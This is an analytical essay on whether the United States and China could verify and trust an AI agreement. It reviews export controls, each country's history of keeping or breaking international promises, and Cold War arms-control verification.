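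In December 2024 the department went further, saying its new rules were meant to limit China's "ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies", meaning its ability to make advanced chips at home, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Trying to stop a rival from making its own chips is closer to what Chinese officials mean by containment than refusing to sell it chips, which is a common precaution.

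Sullivan denied this reading in April 2023, calling the controls "tailored measures" on a narrow slice of technology, not a "technology blockade". Chinese companies could indeed still buy most American goods, but the controls covered the chips that any country needs for the most advanced AI, and they affected civilian companies as well as military ones. Some critics outside China share Beijing's view. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says American efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models.

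The stated aims therefore support part of the Chinese reading. American officials openly sought to hold back China's most advanced computing. They have not said that they want to keep China poor, and they may well want the lead because they fear Chinese weapons. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma in an earlier piece. The same criticism applies to Sullivan's speech.

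To persuade Beijing that the controls are defensive, Washington could say what China would have to do to get them relaxed. A state seeking security would gladly relax some controls in exchange for reliable limits on the weapons it fears, but a state determined to keep China down would not. American officials have seldom named such terms.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's rule against large rentals of computing power looked worse to Beijing because of its timing. The department announced the rule on 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and the rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

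The department said the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule's computing limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is a small fraction of what the largest AI developers use, so the rule affects fairly ordinary companies as well as the leading laboratories. But the article also reports that the department exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, which it would have had no reason to do if it had wanted to damage the Chinese economy in general.

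The department also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this wording suggests that American agencies disagreed. In May, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks with China. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered why the Treasury was restricting Chinese AI when it was expected to lead those talks.

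The timing also has a domestic explanation. In late October, news reports of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation involving the chipmaker Nvidia caused a political scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties in Congress for stricter export controls. The administration was under pressure to act quickly, regardless of Trump's schedule.

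Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that officials in Beijing realised that divisions inside the administration were driving the new controls. Xi still met Trump at the airport, an honour that Chinese leaders rarely give. He might not have done so if he had thought the rule was Trump's considered answer to him.

### Trump's talk of winning

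In September Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this means he would not accept a tie, so it is evidence against the hope that he prefers mutual restraint to a lead. It is weaker evidence that he wants to contain China, because a country can try to win by building better models without stopping its rival from building its own.

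Trump's chip decisions have also been too inconsistent for a plan to contain China. In January 2026 his administration moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which are more powerful than the chips it had allowed before. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". These sales are some of the best evidence against the Chinese reading, since they reduce the lead that Trump says he wants to keep.

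Even chip sales may not reassure Beijing. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of a weaker chip by saying that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials could see the controls as an attempt to hold China back and the sales as an attempt to keep it dependent, and Lutnick's remark gave them grounds for the second belief. But anyone who interprets both selling and refusing to sell as hostile has to say what a friendly American chip policy would look like, because otherwise no American policy could change their mind.

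### Chinese analysts who favour cooperation

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts in track-two talks ask why the United States should lead the conversation on AI safety when it has no general federal law on AI. These experts say that if Americans were really worried, the United States would regulate its own companies before lecturing others. The Americans reply that California has its own law on advanced AI and that existing federal rules cover some uses of AI. They add that a catastrophe that began in the United States would quickly reach China.

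The American reply is only partly convincing. A patchwork of laws is some regulation, but a government that thought a catastrophe was near would probably have done more. The best explanation is probably that the Americans who attend these talks are more worried than those who run the government. If so, the experts' fear is sincere, but Chinese participants are right not to treat it as American policy.

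Other Chinese observers think Washington has historically asked for negotiations when its technological lead was small and relied on pressure when its lead was large. The events of November do not fit this pattern neatly. In a single week, with its lead unchanged, Washington imposed new controls and, according to the Chinese account of the summit, promised more cooperation on AI.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who proposed a way for the two governments to report AI accidents to each other, set out conditions for useful talks in September:

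- Neither government should impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.
- Both should stop describing every development in AI as part of their rivalry.
- Scientists should be able to meet without risking trouble over later travel or academic exchanges.

Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape the discussion. Xiao would start with preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and with having each country name officials the other could contact in an emergency.

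Washington broke the first condition about ten weeks later. Delaying the November rule until after the summit would have met the condition and given Chinese companies only a few more days of access. An American hawk could answer that the condition is a trap, because Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and were due to meet again in December, so a ban on new controls before every meeting would have left few weeks to issue any. The two governments could perhaps agree on a short fixed period without new controls, such as the two weeks before formal AI talks.

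Chinese scholars drew different conclusions from the summit. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed despite his party's losses in the midterm elections. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the meeting would not alter America's choice to compete with China, and that the Chinese "need not harbour excessive illusions", according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Both could be right, because Wu was talking about Trump's attitude and Zhu about America's long-term direction.

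Even the cooperative analysts find inspections harder to accept. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint safety tests would let American intelligence agencies study Chinese models and collect industrial or government data. They would probably refuse to let foreigners examine a model's code and internal workings. But they recognise that promises are hard to verify without such access. American hawks could take a refusal as a sign that China planned to cheat, when China might only be protecting its secrets.

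Many Chinese analysts doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. Some fear that if China accepted real limits on its AI, a later administration could abandon the American commitments and then use the agreement to accuse China of breaking it.

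## How well have China and the United States kept their agreements?

McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments poor, and many Chinese analysts trust American promises no more than he trusts China's. Both views depend on what the two governments did in the past, so we can check them. But people often call a promise broken when a government never clearly made it, or when the government left an agreement in a way its terms allowed. To avoid this confusion, it helps to ask the same five questions about every case:

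1. What did the government promise?
2. Did the promise bind it in law?
3. What did it do?
4. Who says so?
5. What does the accused government answer?

### What Xi promised in 2015

When Xi visited the White House in September 2015, President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2015). This "common understanding" was not a treaty, so it did not legally bind either government, and it left both free to spy for military and political reasons.

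Chinese hacking of American companies fell. According to The Cipher Brief, the American security firm FireEye examined 182 break-ins by 72 Chinese groups and counted more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and only a handful some time after the agreement. The number had therefore roughly halved before Xi's pledge. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates the decline from mid-2014 and reports that 13 suspected Chinese groups were still inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge.

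The hackers may also have become harder to catch, or moved on to other victims. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies rose nearly threefold in early 2016. But a FireEye employee wrote in Lawfare that hacking of Western companies fell sharply even in genetic research, a priority in China's five-year plan.

By 2018 American officials disagreed about whether China was keeping the 2015 agreement on espionage. The US Trade Representative said in the spring that China had broken it, but in July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's compliance, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found little evidence of blatant violations, partly because the agreement's vague wording made a breach hard to demonstrate.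 In November a National Security Agency official said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal, The Washington Times (2018) reported. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers who it said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said their activity violated China's commitment, according to Geller, but China denied the accusation.

China probably cut back for two or three years and then resumed. By the time of the charges, Trump had started a trade war, so China had less to gain from pleasing Washington.

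In his other promise of 2015, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several countries claim. His meaning was unclear, but American officials immediately tried to build on his words, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By the end of 2016 satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on China's artificial islands, and in 2018 American news outlets, citing intelligence officials, reported that China had added missiles. Beijing answered that it was entitled to defend its own territory and that the American warships sailing past were the real militarisation.

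Xi broke no law, and leaders can change their minds after stating their intentions. But few people who heard him in 2015 would have expected missiles three years later. It is reasonable to remember this when he gives an equally vague assurance about keeping AI under human control.

### Trade promises

In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China formally committed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, found that China bought only 57% of the total it had promised. That was $288.8 billion out of $502.4 billion, according to The Wire China (2022). China would have bought more, $302.4 billion, if it had continued at the 2017 rate.

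The pandemic began just as the agreement took effect, and Bown thinks one lesson is not to sign deals that an unforeseen event can make impossible to fulfill. China did much better on farm goods, reaching 83% of its commitment, as Mullen reported in the South China Morning Post. But it fell too far short elsewhere to have kept its promise.

China has kept its more recent promise to buy soybeans. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would buy 12 million tons by the end of the year, then moved the deadline to February. Gu and Cang report in *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge* that China reached the total in January. It is on track to meet its target for 2026.

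In May 2026 the White House said China had agreed to buy $17 billion of other farm goods a year, with a smaller target for the rest of 2026. From January to September China bought $7.2 billion of these goods, the least for those months since 2019, according to HeadTopics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny*. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether this is a breach, because the White House has not announced when purchases began counting toward the target. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) reports that China says further purchases depend on tariff cuts the two sides agreed to in September.

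The dispute over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, is partly about what China promised. China began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025 and announced much wider controls in October. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce that month, the White House said China would issue general licences that amounted to removing the controls. China announced a narrower step, suspending the October controls for a year but keeping the April ones.

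China has mostly done what it announced. It issued general licences for rare earth exports, though only large Chinese companies could get them, according to TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences*. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the United States has not received the supplies it expected. Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* reported that magnet shipments to the United States averaged 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, down from 586 before the controls. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that American rare earth imports were nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *U.S. Rare Earth Imports Still Nearly 75% Below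 Pre-Restriction Levels* (2026).

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" but "step by step". Delivering slowly leaves China something to withhold when Washington imposes new restrictions. American negotiators should expect the same in an AI agreement and write down what each side must do and by when.

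China's record at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in 2001, is better than many Americans suppose. The WTO's rules are binding, and in 2014 its judges upheld a complaint against Chinese limits on rare-earth exports. China scrapped its quotas a few months later. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, found in 2018 that China had not simply ignored any ruling against it.

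China sometimes complied slowly, however. It lost a case over electronic payments in 2012 but did not license a foreign company to clear card payments until 2020, when American Express received the first licence. The US Trade Representative complains more broadly that China joined a system for market economies and kept directing its own economy. China says it has fully honoured its commitments. Both claims can be right, because a government can obey every ruling and still use subsidies and informal pressure that the rules never clearly banned.

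### Hong Kong

In the 1984 Joint Declaration, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Unlike Xi's remark about the Spratlys, this was a treaty registered with the United Nations. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and in 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only candidates it considered patriots could stand. Britain then declared China to be in "ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty.

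China replies that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that Britain has no right to supervise it. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Hong Kong is probably the most serious case against China, because the promise was binding and fairly clear, and Beijing broke it with 26 years left to run. But the promise concerned the Party's control over territory that China considers its own, where Beijing is least willing to compromise. Britain also had no court in which it could sue China and little power to punish it.

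### Weapons

*Reluctant Restraint* (2007), by Evan Medeiros, who later advised Obama on Asia, traces the history of China's promises not to spread dangerous weapons. China sold nuclear and missile technology fairly freely in the 1980s but restricted those sales much more tightly by the early 2000s. Medeiros gives American pressure and incentives much of the credit. In 1997, for instance, China promised not to start new nuclear projects in Iran and dropped the planned sale of a uranium plant, and President Clinton cleared the way for American companies to sell reactors to China. By most accounts, China kept that promise.

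China has a worse record on its missile promises. In 2000 Beijing said it would not help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but American officials kept finding Chinese companies that sold parts to such countries. In 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China over transfers to Iran, North Korea and Syria (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). China says that it enforces its export laws and that such sanctions are illegitimate. The sales do not prove that Beijing ordered them, but after two decades, it either tolerates some of them or cannot stop them. Either would be a concern for an AI agreement that relied on Beijing to police its companies.

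American officials have been more cautious than McGuire about China's compliance with arms control treaties. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) distinguishes violations from "concerns", which are cases too uncertain for a verdict, and lists China's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention as a concern. The officials believe that China had an offensive biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, although it joined the convention in 1984, and they cannot tell whether it ever destroyed what it had. Since 1989, China has filed the yearly declarations that members exchange, and it maintains that it never had such weapons.

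On 6 February 2026, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno made a sharper accusation, that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China and the United States have both signed the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it, so it is not in force. Both governments have said they observe a voluntary halt to testing.

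Outside experts could not determine whether China had conducted the test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that international monitors recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart that day, both far below the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, the smallest explosion their system can reliably detect. Norwegian seismologists said they could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The State Department's own report of April 2025, nearly five years after the alleged test, had found no new problem with China's halt to testing.

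The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a Chinese ambassador called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had indeed said three months earlier that he would resume them. But an American official said that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. China could have made its denial much more convincing by allowing closer stations.

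### American promises

The United States has often left agreements that other countries expected it to keep. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia called this a mistake but did not call it illegal. Bush withdrew without asking the Senate, which had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

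The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, to which China was also a party, is more troubling because Iran kept its commitments and still lost the sanctions relief it had been promised. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the deal was too weak and that its limits expired too soon. American officials had always said the deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, so in their view he broke no law. Iran says he violated both the deal and the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed it.

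In 2016, Obama and Xi jointly announced that their countries were joining the Paris Agreement on climate change. Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. Neither withdrawal violated the agreement, which allows countries to leave and to choose their own emissions targets. But a Chinese official who had planned around American policy would have had to change the plan three times.

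The United States has openly defied trade rulings. In 2020 a WTO panel found that Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. Washington appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges. When panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the Biden administration said that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions. On the narrow question of obeying WTO rulings, China's recent record is arguably better.

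China also has a complaint more closely related to AI. Soon after the two countries agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May 2025, Washington warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. China's commerce ministry said this undermined the truce. American officials replied that China was holding back rare earths. The truce's published text did not mention chips, so the United States had not broken any written term. Similarly, China did not break any of its announced terms on rare earths.

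The closest American parallel to Xi's statement that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratlys is a 1982 joint statement in which the Reagan administration said it "intends gradually to reduce" arms sales to Taiwan. The sales continued, and ten years later the first President Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter jets. American officials say the pledge depended on China's peaceful conduct towards Taiwan, while Beijing calls the sales a plain breach. Americans who find Beijing's reading unfair may be reading Xi's statement in the same way.

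### Leaving an agreement and breaking it

A government withdraws from an agreement when it uses an exit the agreement provides, and violates the agreement when it stays in and does something the agreement forbids. The State Department uses "violation" only for binding agreements. By that standard, Xi's conduct in the Spratlys was not a violation, and neither, on the American view, was Trump's exit from the Iran deal.

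A partner may fear a lawful exit from an agreement almost as much as a secret violation. By the time Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, Iran had already shipped almost all of its enriched uranium abroad. It would have been no better off if he had stayed in the deal and secretly kept the sanctions. The main advantage of a lawful exit is that the warning gives the partner time to prepare.

In AI, that time could matter a lot. Suppose the two countries agree to limit the size of the models they train while Chinese models are seven months behind. If the United States gives six months' notice and leaves, China can prepare to resume training, but with much less computing power than the United States. If China instead trains in secret for six months before anyone notices, it could close most of the gap. American hawks mostly worry about secret cheating, while Chinese analysts mostly worry about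 open withdrawal. Inspections help only with cheating. To address the Chinese worry, negotiators would need long notice periods, or small steps that both sides take at the same time, so that neither has given up much if the other leaves.

### What does a record predict?

Most countries keep most of their agreements, but *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, explains why this may not be encouraging. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many agreements are shallow, so states can keep them easily. For example, a country can easily keep a promise not to build a weapon it never wanted. States gain more by cheating on a deep agreement, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected deep agreements to need stronger enforcement.

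As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose trustworthy and untrustworthy governments both keep shallow promises 95% of the time. Seeing a government keep 20 of them should not change an observer's estimate of whether it is trustworthy. Now suppose a trustworthy government keeps a deep promise 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30%. If the observer began with a 0.3 probability that the government was trustworthy, seeing it keep one deep promise should raise that probability to 0.53.

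States also choose which agreements to sign. Jana von Stein showed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that countries accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions already differed from those that refused. Much of the accepting countries' later good behaviour reflected that difference rather than the rule. McGuire complains that China has refused serious arms control with the United States. If so, China's record there consists mostly of promises that were easy to keep, and even a spotless record would be weak evidence of whether it would keep a harder promise on AI.

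Scholars also disagree about whether leaders pay attention to one another's records. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis look at the rival's present power and interests. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. But British and American officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew.

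Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that leaders may consider a rival's record before a crisis begins, when they decide whether to challenge it. They found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones. This seems a good answer to Press's broadest claim, but both works are about threats, and a country that reliably carries out its threats can still break its promises.

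The evidence that a reputation for keeping promises matters is stronger within a single issue. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of government borrowing, Michael Tomz found that lenders offered worse terms to countries that had defaulted. Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, and that a breach in one area affects another only if observers think the same cause applies in both. If China buys less corn than it promised because its own harvest was good, that is almost no evidence of how it would treat an AI agreement. Withholding rare earths to keep leverage over Washington would be stronger evidence, because China could deny access to AI inspectors for the same reason.

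### Which promises resemble an AI agreement?

The table compares some of the cases. The ratings are rough judgments, and reasonable people could change several of them.

| Promise | How clear? | Cost of keeping it | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: soybeans, 2025 | Clear | Low | Easily | Kept, after the deadline moved |
| China: WTO ruling on rare earths, 2014 | Clear | Moderate | Easily | Kept |
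| China: no new nuclear projects in Iran, 1997 | Clear | Moderate, with a reward | Usually | Kept |
| China: Phase One purchases, 2020 | Clear | High | Easily | Missed by 43% |
| China: Hong Kong, 1984 | Fairly clear | High | Easily | Broken, according to Britain |
| China: commercial hacking, 2015 | Vague | Moderate | With difficulty | Partly kept, then broken, according to American officials |
| China: halt to nuclear tests | Clear | Moderate | Not for the smallest tests | Disputed |
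| United States: missile defences, 1972 | Clear | High by 2001 | Easily | Lawful exit |
| United States: Iran deal, 2015 | Clear | Moderate | Easily | Abandoned while Iran complied |
| United States: arms for Taiwan, 1982 | Vague | High | Easily | Broken, according to China |

Both governments had a poor record of keeping promises that went against their interests, even when the promises were clear and everyone could see what they were doing. The prospect of being caught did little to deter China in Hong Kong or the United States over Iran, because neither expected a punishment that outweighed what it wanted. These cases suggest that inspections alone may not make an AI agreement work.

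A ban on dangerous AI research would most resemble the hacking pledge and the halt to nuclear tests. Software is easy to hide, the same work can have innocent purposes, and a small breach may be impossible to detect. In both cases American officials and outside experts could not agree on whether China had cheated, so the agreements did little to build trust even when China may have been keeping them. A limit on the number of chips in declared data centres would be more like the WTO ruling, because inspectors could count the chips. But if advanced AI is as valuable as both governments believe, keeping either kind of limit would require giving up more than keeping any promise in the table.

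Readers also cannot use the table to estimate how often either country keeps its word, because the cases were not chosen at random. Someone could cite Hong Kong, the Spratlys and Phase One to argue that China breaks every promise, or the WTO ruling, the Iranian projects and the soybeans to argue that it keeps them all. A fairer test would cover every agreement of one kind over a fixed period, using a definition of breach set before anyone looked at the outcomes. It would include many agreements that newspapers don't cover because both sides keep them.

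China's record under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is mixed. China had agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions were rising again, and a year later Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The government cracked down on the Chinese companies that had been breaking the rules, and emissions soon fell back. An AI agreement would also depend on Beijing to control private companies, but neighbouring countries couldn't detect a hidden training run by sampling the air.

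## How did the United States and the Soviet Union make arms agreements without trusting each other?

American and Soviet leaders signed several important arms agreements while each suspected the other of planning to cheat. They mostly did this by limiting weapons that each side could monitor for itself. In 1972 they also agreed to ban biological weapons, which neither side could monitor, and the Soviet Union violated that ban from the day it took effect.

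### Limits that each side could check alone

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev waited hours for each other's messages. The Hotline Agreement of June 1963 set up a direct teletype link between their governments. The agreement required almost no trust, because neither side gave up anything it could have used against the other.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which followed in August, went further by banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Negotiators had spent years trying to ban underground tests as well, but the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev, who suspected them of wanting to spy, would allow no more than three. So the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling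 the air for radioactive dust.

In 1972 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. They used satellites to check compliance with both, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were looking for. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the later success to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without sending anyone into the country.

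Negotiators set limits on things that satellites could count, which were not always the things that mattered most. SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both countries built missiles that carried several.

Signing an arms agreement did not prove that either government wanted peace more than an advantage. Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM negotiations to reduce weapons, make the military balance more stable and give the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union. An expansionist state could have signed for the advantage alone.

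### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The missiles were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials refused because they believed the Americans would use the visits to study other Soviet weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections.

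In the second round, according to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans asked for continuous access to only one production plant. They designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations, but they thought the monitoring would catch enough of them.

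Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty depended mostly on verification. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

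### Why agreements like these are rare

If inspections can replace trust, it is puzzling that rivals so seldom agree to them. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state promises not to arm and another watches it. The promise holds if cheating does not pay, which depends on five things:

- λ, the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period
- *G*, the gain if it succeeds
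- *k*, the cost of trying
- *S*, the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses if the attempt comes to light
- τ, the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded

If we ignore the fact that later rewards are worth less than immediate ones, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for *G*, 0.4 for *k* and 4 for *S*, the watching state needs only a 25% chance of noticing an attempt. The required chance rises to 88% if the gain from cheating doubles, or to 83% if the gain stays the same but the cheat can arm twice as fast.

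A state could usually reach those levels by admitting enough inspectors. But inspectors also see other things, such as how well the state defends its bases, which the rival might use in a war. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without endangering the state that allows them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, so the two states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

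The trade-off also makes it easy to misread a refusal. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and the office that guarded him, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. He had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he still had a reason to keep inspectors out, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and they could have learned how to reach him. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre could be equally misleading.

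### A violation that satellites could see

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide the kind of missile defence the treaty was meant to prevent. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

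Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Few American experts believed them, even among those who most wanted arms control. A letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Violation* recalled that Robert McNamara, George Kennan and two other prominent advocates of arms control had called the radar a violation in 1984, before the Reagan administration published the charge.

Soviet officials also knew that the radar violated the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in December 1986 that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty, in an internal note published by George Washington University. In August 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted privately that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Yet a week later Soviet delegates refused to dismantle it.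 The Americans then said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it. This may be partly true, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier.

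American officials were right about the violation but probably wrong about its purpose. Katayev wrote that the antenna faced inward to cover the north-east, a direction from which missiles might come. So the Soviet Union seems to have been closing a gap in its early warning, not preparing to defend the whole country.

Michael Ruhle, a NATO official, concludes that steady pressure can bring a violator back into compliance. But the pressure took six years to work, and by then Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons. He also had another motive. As The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed, admitting the violation removed one of Washington's arguments for building its own missile defences.

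The United States could wait because the radar was enormous, took years to build and never operated. Reagan signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. He could distrust the Soviet government and still make agreements with it because he would know about most of the important violations long before they could harm the United States.

### A violation that nobody could see

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme in late 1971, a few months before the signing.

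The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of them nominally civilian. In the year before a major war, its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents. Leitenberg found that the weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so he infers they were meant for Europe and China.

Western governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, though President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the outbreak had come from a military laboratory, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But the West learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain.

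American and British leaders then raised the programme privately with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove he knew about it. In 1992 Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme but left the same officers in charge. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

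The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. This case supports the complaint, because the first President Bush signed a major treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991 while the Soviet programme was still running.

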